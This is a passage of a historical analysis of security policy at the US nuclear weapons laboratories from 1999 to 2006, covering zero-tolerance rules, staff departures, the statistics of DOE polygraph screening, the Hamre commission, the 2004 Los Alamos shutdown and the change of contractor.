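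Reporting an error became much riskier for employees in 1999 and 2000. Zero tolerance made punishment more likely, and after Lee's indictment and the grand jury investigation of the hard drives, employees also feared prosecution and prison. Someone who finds a safe unlocked or a disk missing may then stay quiet or look for the disk alone. Until the loss is reported, nobody can trace the disk's movements or work out who might have seen it. Managers also don't learn about the weakness that let it go missing, so the same thing can happen again. Fear makes inspections harder too, because inspectors depend on candid answers from employees. Baker and Hamilton thought this candor had begun to disappear at Los Alamos, and they recommended abolishing zero tolerance for information security.

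The laboratory's management accepted much of this. Browne told the House subcommittee that a climate of fear defeats self-reporting. A Los Alamos spokesman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* that people who expect a criminal investigation "think twice about reporting." But Browne had also set a goal of zero security violations. Since becoming director in 1997, he had fired three employees and suspended four others for serious breaches. He saw no contradiction, because the rules allowed for honest mistakes. He said employees who lost secret material would not necessarily be severely disciplined if they reported it promptly.

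The university followed a similar principle when it punished staff over the drives. William Broad of the New York Times reported that it proposed disciplinary action, including one possible dismissal, because of the three-week delay in reporting the loss. It eventually disciplined some employees but fired nobody, according to CBS News' *Los Alamos Scientists Disciplined*. Punishing employees more for hiding a mistake than for making it should encourage reporting, but only if they believe that honest reports will be treated as honest. Browne could not promise that while the FBI was conducting a criminal investigation.

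The team may have had reasons other than fear for keeping quiet about the missing drives for 24 days. The laboratory was closed for two of those weeks. Some employees also told Baker and Hamilton that the drives did not count as "missing" until May 30, when the team confirmed that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Managers rejected this and said that the eight-hour deadline for reporting had started on May 7. Baker and Hamilton observed that anyone who sincerely held such a view did not understand the rules or did not respect them.

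The place where the drives turned up is more suggestive, because if searchers had checked it properly, someone must have put the drives there later and said nothing, perhaps for fear of prison. One employee advised the reviewers to offer an amnesty, with a reasonable administrative punishment, if they wanted the truth. Nobody offered one, and the truth did not come out.

Incident counts cannot settle the question. Gusterson told Morgan in July 2000 that violations were down that year, and Browne reported the same in April 2001, but neither gave figures. Browne took the fall as a sign of progress, but fewer reports would also follow from Baker and Hamilton's argument. Telling the two apart would require a measure that does not depend on people reporting their own violations, such as surprise inventories carried out the same way before and after the crackdown. The laboratory had no such series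 because it had stopped taking inventories of secret documents in 1993.

### What the staff said

Baker and Hamilton printed some two dozen comments from the August sessions. Some mocked the new rules: "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Several employees described from experience the reluctance to report. One said that a year earlier he would have tried to work with the security staff, but that he was now scared and would not talk to anybody, which was "not the best way to keep security in this place." Another recalled that three or four years earlier DOE's Albuquerque office had encouraged staff to report more violations, and that after the number of reports shot up, officials "started coming after us." If that is right, the problem predated zero tolerance.

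Not all speakers wanted looser security. One complained that background investigations had deteriorated and wanted to keep people with the lower-level "L" clearance out of the building. Another said the government had relaxed security in recent years over the laboratory's objections.

The comments are good evidence that some people in X Division and NEST, the two most affected groups, were frightened, and that at least one had decided not to cooperate. They cannot show how common this was, because the reviewers chose which remarks to print and, although they called them representative, did not indicate how many people agreed with each one. Both groups were under investigation, so they were probably more frightened than the rest of the laboratory.

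Comments like these are even weaker evidence of causes. One employee claimed that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half of the laboratory's computing scientists in three years. The number may be roughly right for one group, but most of those three years came before Lee's dismissal and zero tolerance, which were at most 17 months old. Something else must have caused many of the early departures.

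### Why people left

The likeliest cause was the technology boom. The journalist Katie Hafner reported in September 2000 that a senior scientist earning $90,000 at a government laboratory could raise his salary by half at a private company and get stock options as well. Her figures show departures concentrated in computing:

| Group | Departures |
|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories overall, traditionally | about 4% a year |
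| Some computing groups at Sandia | 11% a year |
| Some parts of Livermore | 12% a year |
| Advanced Computing Laboratory, Los Alamos | 41% (14 of 34) had left within a year or were preparing to |
| Private industry | close to 25% a year |

NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, which designed no nuclear weapons and had no spy scandal, was also losing engineers to start-ups, and some of them had become millionaires. Money alone could therefore draw many engineers away from a government computing group in 2000.

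Money doesn't as easily explain why Los Alamos did so much worse than Livermore, which is only 40 miles from San Francisco and had technology companies moving in next door. This suggests that conditions at Los Alamos mattered too. But the 41 percent figure comes from the laboratory's hardest-hit group and includes people who had not yet left. One employer can also distort the figures for a group of 34 people. Pete Beckman, a Los Alamos computer scientist, went to the software company TurboLinux in April 2000, and four colleagues left with him.

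Beckman had not minded earning 30 percent less than he could in industry while he thought he had the best job in the world, "but you can only put up with so much." On this view, the crackdown removed the reasons for turning down higher pay that had always been available. Dave Rakestraw, who left Sandia to found a company, thought the Lee prosecution had affected the lab, but he stressed the growing competition for research funds and the lure of getting rich.

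Budget cuts probably reduced the supply of young scientists more than anything else did. Congress had cut the share of their budgets that the laboratories could spend on research of their own choosing by one-third, from 6 percent to 4 percent. Browne reported in 2001 that the number of postdoctoral fellows paid from this money fell by 38 percent in fiscal 2000. He blamed both the cut and a shortage of qualified applicants, which he assumed was due to bad publicity. The cut alone could account for most of the fall, but the freeze on hiring foreign nationals must also have contributed. The total number of fellows was still down by a quarter in fiscal 2001, but it was recovering. Browne had also held back hiring in general because he expected a new administration to change the budget.

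Sandia hired fewer than 100 people in the first eight months of 2000, compared with more than 400 the year before. Joan Woodard, a vice president there, attributed the drop to budget problems and blamed low morale on polygraphs, travel limits and spy scandals (Fleck, 2000, *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting*).

Decaying buildings were a long-standing complaint. Domenici joked that some laboratory buildings were old enough for historic preservation laws to protect them. Baker and Hamilton linked the problem to security, noting that overcrowding had led NEST to share its vault with another program. The fire hurt morale and left some work areas permanently closed, but both it and the hard-drive inquiry came too late to explain departures before May 2000.

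Officials disagreed about recruitment. Domenici told the Senate that the intake of top young scientists was at an all-time low. Los Alamos's spokesman said in September 2000 that neither the number nor the quality of applicants had fallen, but that more people were refusing offers, and that Asians and Asian Americans had almost stopped accepting the most prestigious positions. Seven months later Browne described a shortage of qualified applicants. All three wanted Congress to restore money or ease the rules. The spokesman's account deserves some weight because he said applications had not fallen, even though a decline would have helped his case. His account is also consistent with people still wanting to apply to the laboratory but finding it less attractive after comparing it with other offers.

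### The argument that security was still too lax

Many members of Congress drew the opposite lesson from the missing drives. Senator Richard Bryan, a Democrat, saw a decades-old "culture of indifference to security" in the laboratories. Secretary Richardson declined to attend the June 14 hearing, and the senators left an empty chair for him at the witness table. Kyl reminded them that Richardson had declared the previous year that the country's nuclear secrets were safe and secure.

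The vault's access controls supported the critics' case. Twenty-six people could enter it alone, and nobody had to record who came in or what they took. At the House Committee on Commerce hearing *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), Fred Upton said about half of the 26 were not NEST members and had no need to see the drives. The laboratory had not changed the combination since 1996, although people had come off the access list after that.

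DOE had inspected vault operations at Los Alamos 19 times since 1994 without raising any of these problems, and in late 1999 it gave the laboratory's security its highest rating. DOE's inspector general alleged that laboratory managers had raised some internal ratings to look better, which Browne disputed. Upton placed much of the blame on DOE, whose requirements were so low that almost any arrangement met them. Until 1992 the department had made the laboratories number every secret document, count them every three years and get permission before copying one. It then dropped these requirements under a government-wide policy, and in 1998 it dropped most of the equivalent rules for top secret documents. Browne estimated that restoring a full inventory at Los Alamos would cost at least $60 million, and about $25 million a year after that.

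Warren Rudman, whose panel had urged DOE in 1999 to restore strict control of classified documents, complained in Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* of infighting in the department and "too little attention paid to the report." He dismissed the hiring of four-star generals as "a bunch of fig leaves." His criticism was partly unfair, since DOE had introduced computer security measures in 1999 and Congress had adopted his panel's main proposal when it created the NNSA. But senators accused the administration of obstructing the new agency, whose first head was still awaiting confirmation on the morning of the June hearing. Rudman was right about document control, the advice most relevant to the missing drives. DOE acted on it only after they disappeared, when Richardson ordered encryption, entry logs and constant monitoring of vaults.

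Each side's argument fits a different part of the chronology. Between the January audit and May 7, the drives could have been gone for weeks or months without anyone noticing, because nobody had to count them or sign them out. Fear of punishment does not explain why a loss in that period would have gone unnoticed. After May 7, at least two people knew the drives were missing, and a rule already required them to report the loss immediately, so more rules of the same kind would not have helped.

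Baker and Hamilton wanted many of the same controls as Rudman, including sign-out procedures, bar codes, encryption and an end to shared vaults. They disagreed with those who wanted to threaten individuals. Such controls also work when employees are afraid to speak. In September 2000 a laboratory-wide inventory showed that two ten-year-old floppy disks were missing, and staff found them a day later, attached to a paper report in a secure area.

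Stupak, a Michigan Democrat on Upton's subcommittee, and other members asked Richardson to end the University of California's contract, arguing that it had failed to protect secrets. DOE instead extended the contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore in January 2001 for three more years. The new terms required the university to bring in outside security experts and allowed the department to withhold all or part of the university's fee if it failed to meet security requirements.

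## Polygraph tests and the search for a balance, 2000 to 2006

In the autumn of 2000 the Department of Energy (DOE) commissioned two studies of security measures it had already imposed. The department's *Secretary Richardson Commissions Study to Strengthen Science and Security* (2000) announced in October that John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, would examine how the laboratories could do first-rate science and still keep secrets. Baker and Hamilton had urged such a study. In November the department hired the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether polygraph screening worked. By then DOE had been screening employees for more than a year and a half, and Congress had twice ordered it to screen more of them.

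### Who had to take the test

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner judges whether the questions about spying provoked stronger reactions than control questions. DOE's examiners asked about six subjects: espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorized foreign contacts, and deliberate damage to government or defense systems. A session took about two and a half hours if nothing suspicious came up, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the report from the Academy's study. Employees could refuse the test, but DOE could then keep them out of the job that required it.

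In 1988 Congress had restricted employers' use of polygraphs to screen staff, with an exception for contractors doing nuclear defense work for DOE. The government could therefore test weapon designers who worked for the University of California. The number of people it meant to test changed repeatedly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* and later Senate testimony show:

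| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | DOE starts screening staff in high-risk programs | about 800 |
| August 1999 | DOE proposes to add contractors with access to its most sensitive secrets | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes screening compulsory and widens it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Richardson says a smaller program would be enough | 800 |
| 2003 | Rules in force after Congress widened the program again in October 2000 | potentially over 20,000 |
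| September 2003 | DOE's deputy secretary recommends a narrower program | about 4,500, plus random tests among 6,000 others |
| 2006 to 2007 | DOE's estimate under its new rule | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Laboratory staff objected mainly that the test did not work and that a wrong result could wreck an honest person's career. In 2000 the Redmond panel, which the House Intelligence Committee had set up to review counterintelligence at the weapons laboratories, called the polygraph an essential tool. But it found that many employees had a "very negative" attitude toward the test, some for rational reasons and others for emotional ones. The panel thought scientists were especially hard to test, because they were used to precise and reliable methods and the polygraph was neither.

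The questions were also vague. An examiner investigating a theft can ask whether someone took a particular file home, but a screening examiner has no event to ask about and must ask questions such as "Have you had any unauthorized foreign contact?" A physicist who had talked to Chinese colleagues at a conference and was unsure whether the rules required a report might react strongly while telling the truth.

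### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the Academy's committee, which released its findings in October 2002. The committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All of them tested for lies about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which volunteers had little to lose if they were caught, and most were too weak to have won funding from the government's main science agencies. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph can detect lies about a specific incident at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have no training in how to beat it. It judged that screening was almost certainly less accurate. The laboratories already had reason to doubt screening because officials had read Wen Ho Lee's charts in conflicting ways.

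The committee's main argument holds even for a better test than this. The committee imagined an agency that screens 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, using a test with an accuracy of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It expected any real screening program to be less accurate. Officials have to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. Some loyal employees are nervous and some spies are calm, so the test will misjudge some of both wherever the cutoff is.

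Suppose an agency wants to catch eight of the ten spies among its 10,000 employees. At this level of accuracy, a cutoff low enough to do that also fails about 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people. Two spies pass, and 1,606 people fail, with nothing in their charts to separate the eight spies from the rest. The agency can then investigate all 1,606 or hold up their careers.

If officials raise the cutoff so that only very strong reactions count, the number of failures among loyal employees falls to 39, or 0.4 percent. An agency could easily investigate that many people, but eight of the ten spies now pass.

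| | Low cutoff, to catch most spies | High cutoff, to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

With the high cutoff, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

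These results arise mostly because spies are rare. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, the low cutoff would fail 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so five out of six people who failed would be guilty. Police experience with the polygraph is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work at a laboratory. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, responded to critics by citing 80 studies that it said showed accuracy of 80 to 98 percent. Even if a screening test were right about 98 percent of both spies and loyal employees, it would fail about 200 loyal people along with the ten spies. At 80 percent, it would fail nearly 2,000 loyal people.

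The bottom row of the table worried the committee most. Before any test, an employee in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, and passing with the high cutoff lowers that only to about 1 in 1,250. DOE reported so few failures that the committee concluded the department was in effect using a high cutoff. Yet the National Research Council reported that when committee members talked to polygraph and counterintelligence officials at several agencies, they found a widespread belief that passing "cleared" a person. Officials who believed this might relax the checks that had a better chance of catching a spy. The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed three such tests over 15 years, at least until he had done considerable damage.

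Wrong results might also be more common for some people than for others. The committee cited evidence that truthful people may react to the questions as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. It recommended research on the problem but did not estimate its size. The possibility mattered at laboratories where Asian American employees already felt that colleagues doubted their loyalty.

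The committee concluded that screening gave DOE "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats, and that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on. In his opening statement to the press, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, Fienberg (2002) called it a "blunt instrument." The committee accepted that screening might deter spies and prompt confessions, but these effects depend on what people believe about the machine. The committee knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one, and it expected the effect to fade as evidence against the test accumulated.

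### How DOE kept the tests and then cut them back

The Federation of American Scientists predicted in *National Academy on Polygraph Testing* (Secrecy News, 2002) that the government would probably drop the polygraph requirement, but it did not. A union of Livermore scientists and engineers asked the NNSA to suspend the tests, which more than 750 Livermore and Sandia employees in California faced. According to a newspaper account in *Polygraph News*, a collection kept by a campaign against the polygraph, the agency's acting head did not agree, and the union turned to Congress.

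Congress had told DOE in December 2001 to write new polygraph rules that took the Academy's study into account. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the existing program, citing the war on terrorism and the military operations in Iraq. Most public comments were critical, and some managers at the weapons laboratories warned about morale and recruitment. New Mexico's two senators, Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, also objected. Both had laboratory employees among their constituents, but Bingaman relied on the committee's figures, estimating that testing 20,000 people would put about 3,000 innocent ones under further review.

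DOE changed its position that September, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, said he found the committee's concerns compelling and would recommend compulsory screening for only the roughly 4,500 people with regular access to the most sensitive information. About 6,000 others would face random tests.

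McSlarrow gave the fullest official defense of screening. He had read classified summaries from other agencies and said that screening there had exposed applicants sent by foreign governments, and that employees had admitted during tests to passing classified information to foreign intelligence officers or planning to do so. He gave no figures, so senators could not weigh these cases against the number of innocent people who had failed. But the committee had not seen such summaries, and had agreed that people confess during polygraph sessions.

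He also argued that no investigative lead is perfect. Agencies follow up anonymous tips even though many are false, and some spies pass background checks. DOE would therefore use a failed test only as a reason to look further. This followed the committee's advice on handling failed tests, but the comparison with tips is too generous. A tipster usually alleges something that investigators can check, while a strong reaction to a question about espionage gives them nothing specific to check. The committee pointed out that doctors who screen for a rare disease normally use a more accurate test or have a better one for following up, and the polygraph has no such backup.

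Under a program McSlarrow had ordered his staff to review, DOE had been giving some people interim clearances before completing their background checks, partly because they had passed a polygraph. The committee had warned about this misplaced confidence in polygraphs.

Representative Ellen Tauscher of California told the senators that testing fewer people made little difference to a scientist whose career could end with one false result. She was right that a smaller program would not make the tests more accurate, but it would put fewer people at risk and reduce the cost of investigating those who failed.

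DOE published a proposal along McSlarrow's lines in January 2005. It received comments from ten sources, of which one supported using the polygraph as a central part of the program. In the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), the department went further and gave up routine screening. Counterintelligence staff would instead review the personnel files of people in certain high-risk positions before they started and every five years afterward. DOE would require a polygraph only in five situations:

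- the review turned up a foreign connection that justified a test;
- an employee was to work within DOE on another agency's activity, and that agency required a test;
- an employee was moving temporarily to another agency that asked for one;
- the employee came up in a random selection;
- DOE was investigating a specific incident.

DOE also promised not to deny anyone access to information solely because of a test result. It said it could not abolish polygraphs, because Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph program.

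The new rule addressed the committee's statistical objection better than the earlier proposals had. People with an unexplained foreign connection are more likely to be spies than employees in general, so a failed test means more. Random tests don't have this advantage, because spies are as rare among the people tested as among employees in general. DOE defended random tests as a deterrent. The committee had said that unpredictable tests probably deter better than scheduled ones, but it had also been struck by how little scientific evidence there was about deterrence. The rule took effect on October 30, 2006, and was still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in August 2026.

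Nobody published a count of the scientists who left the laboratories, or turned down jobs there, because of the polygraph. The claim that it hurt recruitment is based on what managers and employees said. McSlarrow, while defending the program, acknowledged that it might drive away irreplaceable people and that losing them would harm national security.

### What the Hamre commission found

Hamre's commission had 19 members, including Baker and Hamilton; William Webster, who had headed both the FBI and the CIA; James Schlesinger, the first energy secretary; Burton Richter, a former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center; and Michael May, a former director of Livermore. Abraham kept the commission on when he took office in 2001 and asked it to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science. It studied all of DOE's laboratories, including those that did no classified work,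 because the new rules had affected them too. It delivered its report, *Science and Security in the 21st Century*, in May 2002.

The Commission on Science and Security concluded that the way DOE was running its laboratories put both their secrets and their research in danger. It blamed five problems:

- **Management.** Headquarters, field offices, contractors and laboratories formed so many layers that it was hard to hold anyone accountable.
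- **Trust.** Cooperation between scientists and the security and counterintelligence staff had been badly damaged.
- **Priorities.** DOE had no department-wide way of deciding which assets most needed protection, so its security spending had no underlying logic.
- **Tools.** Security budgets had grown sharply, but almost none of the money went to replacing a system that ran on paper and manual labor.
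- **Computers.** Cyber security ranked too low.

In "Science and Security at Risk," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hamre said he thought DOE's management problems were older than the scandals but that the reforms imposed afterward had made them "dramatically worse." For example, DOE and the NNSA now had separate counterintelligence programs under separate chiefs, which split up information that investigators needed to see together. The commission wanted one person in charge of both.

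Several of the commission's recommendations would have reversed the 1999 measures. It called a separate security budget, like the one Richardson had created, "a flawed concept." It wanted each laboratory director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, with control of the money and strict accountability for the results. It also wanted DOE to redefine zero tolerance so that managers could use judgment, and to use polygraph screening sparingly, as the Defense Department did.

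The commission also wanted DOE to stop using the label "sensitive unclassified information." Hamre reported that nobody could define the category, that laboratories had invented their own labels, and that staff were cutting back international work because they feared breaking the vague rules on deemed exports. The commission recommended that DOE either classify information that needed protection or place it in a single, clearly defined category for official use only.

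These proposals relied on directors to protect secrets without being forced to, and the record before 1999 gave some reason to doubt that they would. For instance, the commission suggested that directors decide how much advance screening to require for visitors to unclassified work. Los Alamos and Sandia had similar discretion in the mid-1990s and checked about 5 percent of their visitors from sensitive countries. The commission also called for better data on visitors and rigorous outside oversight, but DOE's oversight had often been weak.

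### Can security and science support each other?

Hamre argued that openness and secrecy serve the same purpose. The United States stays ahead of its rivals by making discoveries faster and by slowing down those who would steal them, so a rule that drives away good scientists can weaken national security even if it stops some leaks.

Security officers and scientists also needed each other's knowledge. Security officers know which governments are trying to steal what, but they need scientists to tell them which details of a design matter. Scientists may not recognize an approach by a foreign agent, but they routinely gather information about visiting researchers that counterintelligence officers could use. Hamre wrote that scientists who regard the rules as arbitrary find ways around them, as anyone would. He compared secret work to a few islands in an ocean of open science, and warned that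 an agency trying to guard the whole ocean would guard the islands badly.

The commission's evidence came from 18 months of visits and discussions. It met no scientist who thought that protecting national security information was unimportant, and no security officer who thought scientists could do without outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about which risks were serious. The commission also repeatedly found confusion over who was in charge. These accounts are good evidence that the groups distrusted each other and that DOE was badly organized. They are weaker evidence that both groups valued science and security, because people are unlikely to tell a commission on science and security that either one doesn't matter.

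The evidence that the crackdown had harmed science was thinner. Bourge's *Security imperils research at govt. labs* cites anonymous scientists at two of the laboratories, who said that the new rules had hindered recruitment, especially from abroad, and delayed some highly classified projects. They described the effects on unclassified work as mostly administrative. Bourge also reported that after the Lee case DOE had stopped foreign scientists from continuing unclassified research at places such as Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois with no weapons work. Yet Hamre's figures, which he used to show how international science had become, show foreign students rising from 16 to 19 percent of staff at DOE's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000. This suggests that the crackdown had not emptied those laboratories of foreigners by 2000.

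The argument that security and science support each other is strongest for particular measures. Automatic access controls can replace slow manual checks while making theft harder, and a clear chain of command helps everyone. Polygraph tests, by contrast, put off scientists and caught few spies. The commission also asked DOE to weigh the "trade-offs between security and the science (programmatic) mission," which assumes that the two sometimes conflict. A laboratory that needs a foreign specialist for work close to weapons physics has to accept either more risk or worse science, however well its managers cooperate.

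The National Research Council's committee, which published soon afterward, approved of the commission's emphasis on making espionage harder, because that reduces the damage a spy can do even if no test catches him. But it criticized the commission for keeping some polygraph screening without explaining why or saying how DOE should treat people who passed.

### What DOE carried out

When Abraham released the commission's report in June 2002, DOE said it had "begun to implement" 39 of the 45 recommendations. Its examples were better coordination between scientists and counterintelligence officers and a budget planned over several years (quoted in AIP, *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs*, 2002).

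The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because DOE was grading itself and beginning to implement a recommendation could mean little more than assigning it to an office. Some of the work had also started before the report appeared. The department's list of accomplishments in Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* included a trial of biometric identification in classified areas, which had begun in October 2001, and a working group on terrorism intelligence formed that autumn. Abraham said the report validated the approach DOE was already taking. The commission had been briefing the department throughout its study, however, so the commission may have prompted some of these steps. Its director, Witkowsky, wrote the following January in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that it was still too early to measure results.

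The change in polygraph policy is the best-documented case of DOE adopting one of the commission's recommendations, and it took more than four years. Congress had ordered new rules before the commission reported, and DOE based its changes on the Academy's findings, so the commission was not the main cause.

An approach that guarded the most important secrets more closely and accepted some risk elsewhere was harder to adopt for political reasons. David Albright, a physicist who ran a Washington institute on nuclear policy, told Bourge that laboratory security officials had long resisted it because they did not want Congress to ask why they had not tried to prevent every leak.

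## The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004 and the change of management

In July 2004, two years after Hamre's commission reported, Los Alamos director Peter Nanos stopped almost all work at the laboratory because of a laser accident and the reported loss of two classified computer disks. Nanos, a former admiral, had succeeded John Browne in 2003. The disks turned out never to have existed, and some work did not return to normal for ten months.

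### A laser accident and two missing disks

Staff reported the disks missing on July 7. On July 14 a laser partially blinded an undergraduate student who was not wearing the required eye protection. Two days later Nanos suspended all but critical activities. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened. They said the cover-up set the loss of these disks apart from earlier losses. In March, staff had properly reported that someone had destroyed a classified disk without the right paperwork, and no general shutdown followed.

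The laboratory's safety record had also been getting worse. GAO listed ten other accidents since April 2003, including two that nearly killed workers and one that contaminated two employees with plutonium. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents rose from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. The NNSA's site manager, who had arrived that April, thought the safety culture much less rigorous than at other DOE sites. Brad Holian, a physicist at the laboratory, compared safety records during the idle weeks and concluded that Los Alamos had led comparable DOE laboratories in safety since 2000, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). He and the manager could both be right, because he was judging results rather than working habits, and careless habits can go a long time without hurting anyone.

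The laboratory divided its work into 384 activities and ranked them by risk. The 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, all had permission to resume by August 18. Before work could resume, every employee had to meet a supervisor one-on-one and complete assigned reading and training. The 25 moderately hazardous activities had permission by mid-December. The 18 most hazardous, such as those using nuclear materials or classified disks, took longest, and the shutdown officially ended on May 27, 2005.

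Reviews of the two riskier groups found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and the laboratory had to fix 430 of them before work restarted. It also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 vaults staffed by security specialists. Stopping the 341 low-risk activities contributed little to these gains. Before July the site manager had discussed halting facilities one at a time, which might have uncovered many of the same problems at a much lower cost.

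Investigators found that employees had created inventory numbers for two disks that were never made, and later falsified the records to hide the error. Nanos said someone had signed the inventory sheet without taking an inventory. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the laboratory thought it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not falsified the sheet. It fired both employees. By November 2004, *Physics Today* reported four dismissals and eight lesser punishments over the accident and the disks.

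Baker and Hamilton had warned in 2000 that fear of punishment would lead staff to hide mistakes. The false inventory fits that warning, but it is unclear whether the two employees were afraid or just careless. Shutting down the whole laboratory over a reported loss probably made other staff more reluctant to report losses.

### What the shutdown cost

The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, and the NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million. Most of the difference came from how they counted staff time and overhead, as GAO's breakdown shows:

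| Millions of dollars | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of program staff | 74 | 196 |
| Support costs | 23 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

GAO explained the staff-time figures using a hypothetical unit with a daily payroll of $10,000, where 40 percent of the work was low-risk. Once the low-risk work restarted, the laboratory counted a loss of $6,000 a day. The NNSA kept counting $10,000 until the unit's last activity resumed, because nobody had recorded what employees were doing. The laboratory also left out staff who had returned to work but supported programs that were still idle. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million.

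GAO concluded that nobody could calculate the true cost. It was probably between $155 million and the NNSA's estimate of $370 million, which the agency itself said was too high. The University of California had a reason to keep the estimate low, because the NNSA could refuse to reimburse it. A laboratory spokesman told Physics Today that the focus on safety and security "didn't cost anything above normal operating costs." The shutdown did add little to the budget, but the government was paying for research that scientists could not do.

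Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, which every nuclear weapon needs, because the shutdown kept Los Alamos from supplying a component. Los Alamos also sent home visiting researchers, some from foreign universities, who had come to use its high-strength magnets. It canceled a course for international nuclear inspectors, and some inspectors went into the field without the training. Other DOE sites spent about $13 million after the deputy energy secretary ordered them to stop using classified disks until they had counted them.

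According to program managers, almost all the major programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, and the nuclear weapons program had changed only one major delivery date. The managers had an interest in looking reliable, but Navy officials agreed that the main warhead projects were on schedule. The recovery used up spare time in the schedules, leaving scientists less time to analyze tests or correct a design if a result was unexpected.

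Joe Barton, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported the shutdown but objected that taxpayers were paying for the university's failures, according to the committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*. The NNSA found nearly all the shutdown costs allowable and proposed to refuse only $14.3 million.

### Anger, departures and a new contractor

Nanos insulted many of the people he needed to persuade, calling rule-breakers "cowboys and buttheads" and speaking of "a culture of arrogance." Holian told Physics Today that a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but a two-month shutdown made no sense. Rhonald Keinigs, a weapons scientist, denied that scientific culture had caused the problems. John Holzrichter, a retired Livermore employee, and others feared that experienced scientists would leave or retire early and that young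 ones would avoid the weapons laboratories.

These were predictions, and GAO did not count resignations or retirements in its review. Nanos resigned in 2005. The laboratory had four directors between 1945 and 1997, but Michael Anastasio, who took over in 2006, was its fourth new director in nine years.

The 2004 shutdown strengthened the case of the University of California's critics, but the university had already lost its exclusive hold on the laboratory. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had announced in 2003 that DOE would invite bids to run the laboratory, citing "systematic management failures," according to Lucibella and Levine in *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*. The university joined Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS in a consortium that took over Los Alamos in June 2006. A similar consortium, which also included the research organization Battelle,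 took over Livermore in October 2007.

The government wanted private-sector accountability and raised the management fees to attract companies. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) estimated how much more each laboratory then had to pay out of its own budget:

| Added annual cost, millions of dollars | Los Alamos | Livermore |
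|---|---|---|
| Management fee | 40 to 50 | 30 |
| State and local taxes | 65 | 2 less than before |
| Pensions | 30 | 30 |
| Health care | none listed | 10 |
| Total | about 140 | about 70 |

Taxes rose at Los Alamos because New Mexico taxed private contractors but not a public university. The total equaled about 8 percent of what the laboratory received from DOE for science and engineering in fiscal 2010. These are rough estimates. Livermore's director estimated the increase there at $130 million, almost twice the council's figure. The government saved money on the university's pension plan, but the laboratories did not get the savings.

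Livermore lost far more staff than Los Alamos. Between 2006 and 2008 it laid off about 440 people, including some 150 scientists and engineers, and almost 1,500 others accepted buyouts. Its workforce fell from about 9,000 to 7,000. Lucibella and Levine reported that Los Alamos had avoided significant layoffs. Livermore's spokeswoman blamed the staff losses on the new costs, a lower budget, inflation and rising medical bills.

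The contract also changed managers' incentives. About 70 percent of the fee depended on yearly performance, but only 6 to 10 percent of that portion depended directly on the quality of science and engineering. Terry Wallace, who ran science programs at Los Alamos, said that the annual contract rewarded compliance with federal rules and that there were no DOE rules about science. Wallace was a senior manager under the new contract, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

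### Gusterson's three phases of decline

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had studied nuclear weapons scientists since 1987, thought these events were part of a longer decline caused by outside reformers. *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Gusterson 2011) divides the decline into three phases: the overreaction to the Lee case and the missing hard drives, Nanos's leadership, and management for profit. He wrote that staff described morale as the worst in the laboratory's history. In his view, politicians mistook one man's misconduct for a culture of arrogance, then blamed that culture for problems caused by how the laboratory organized its work.

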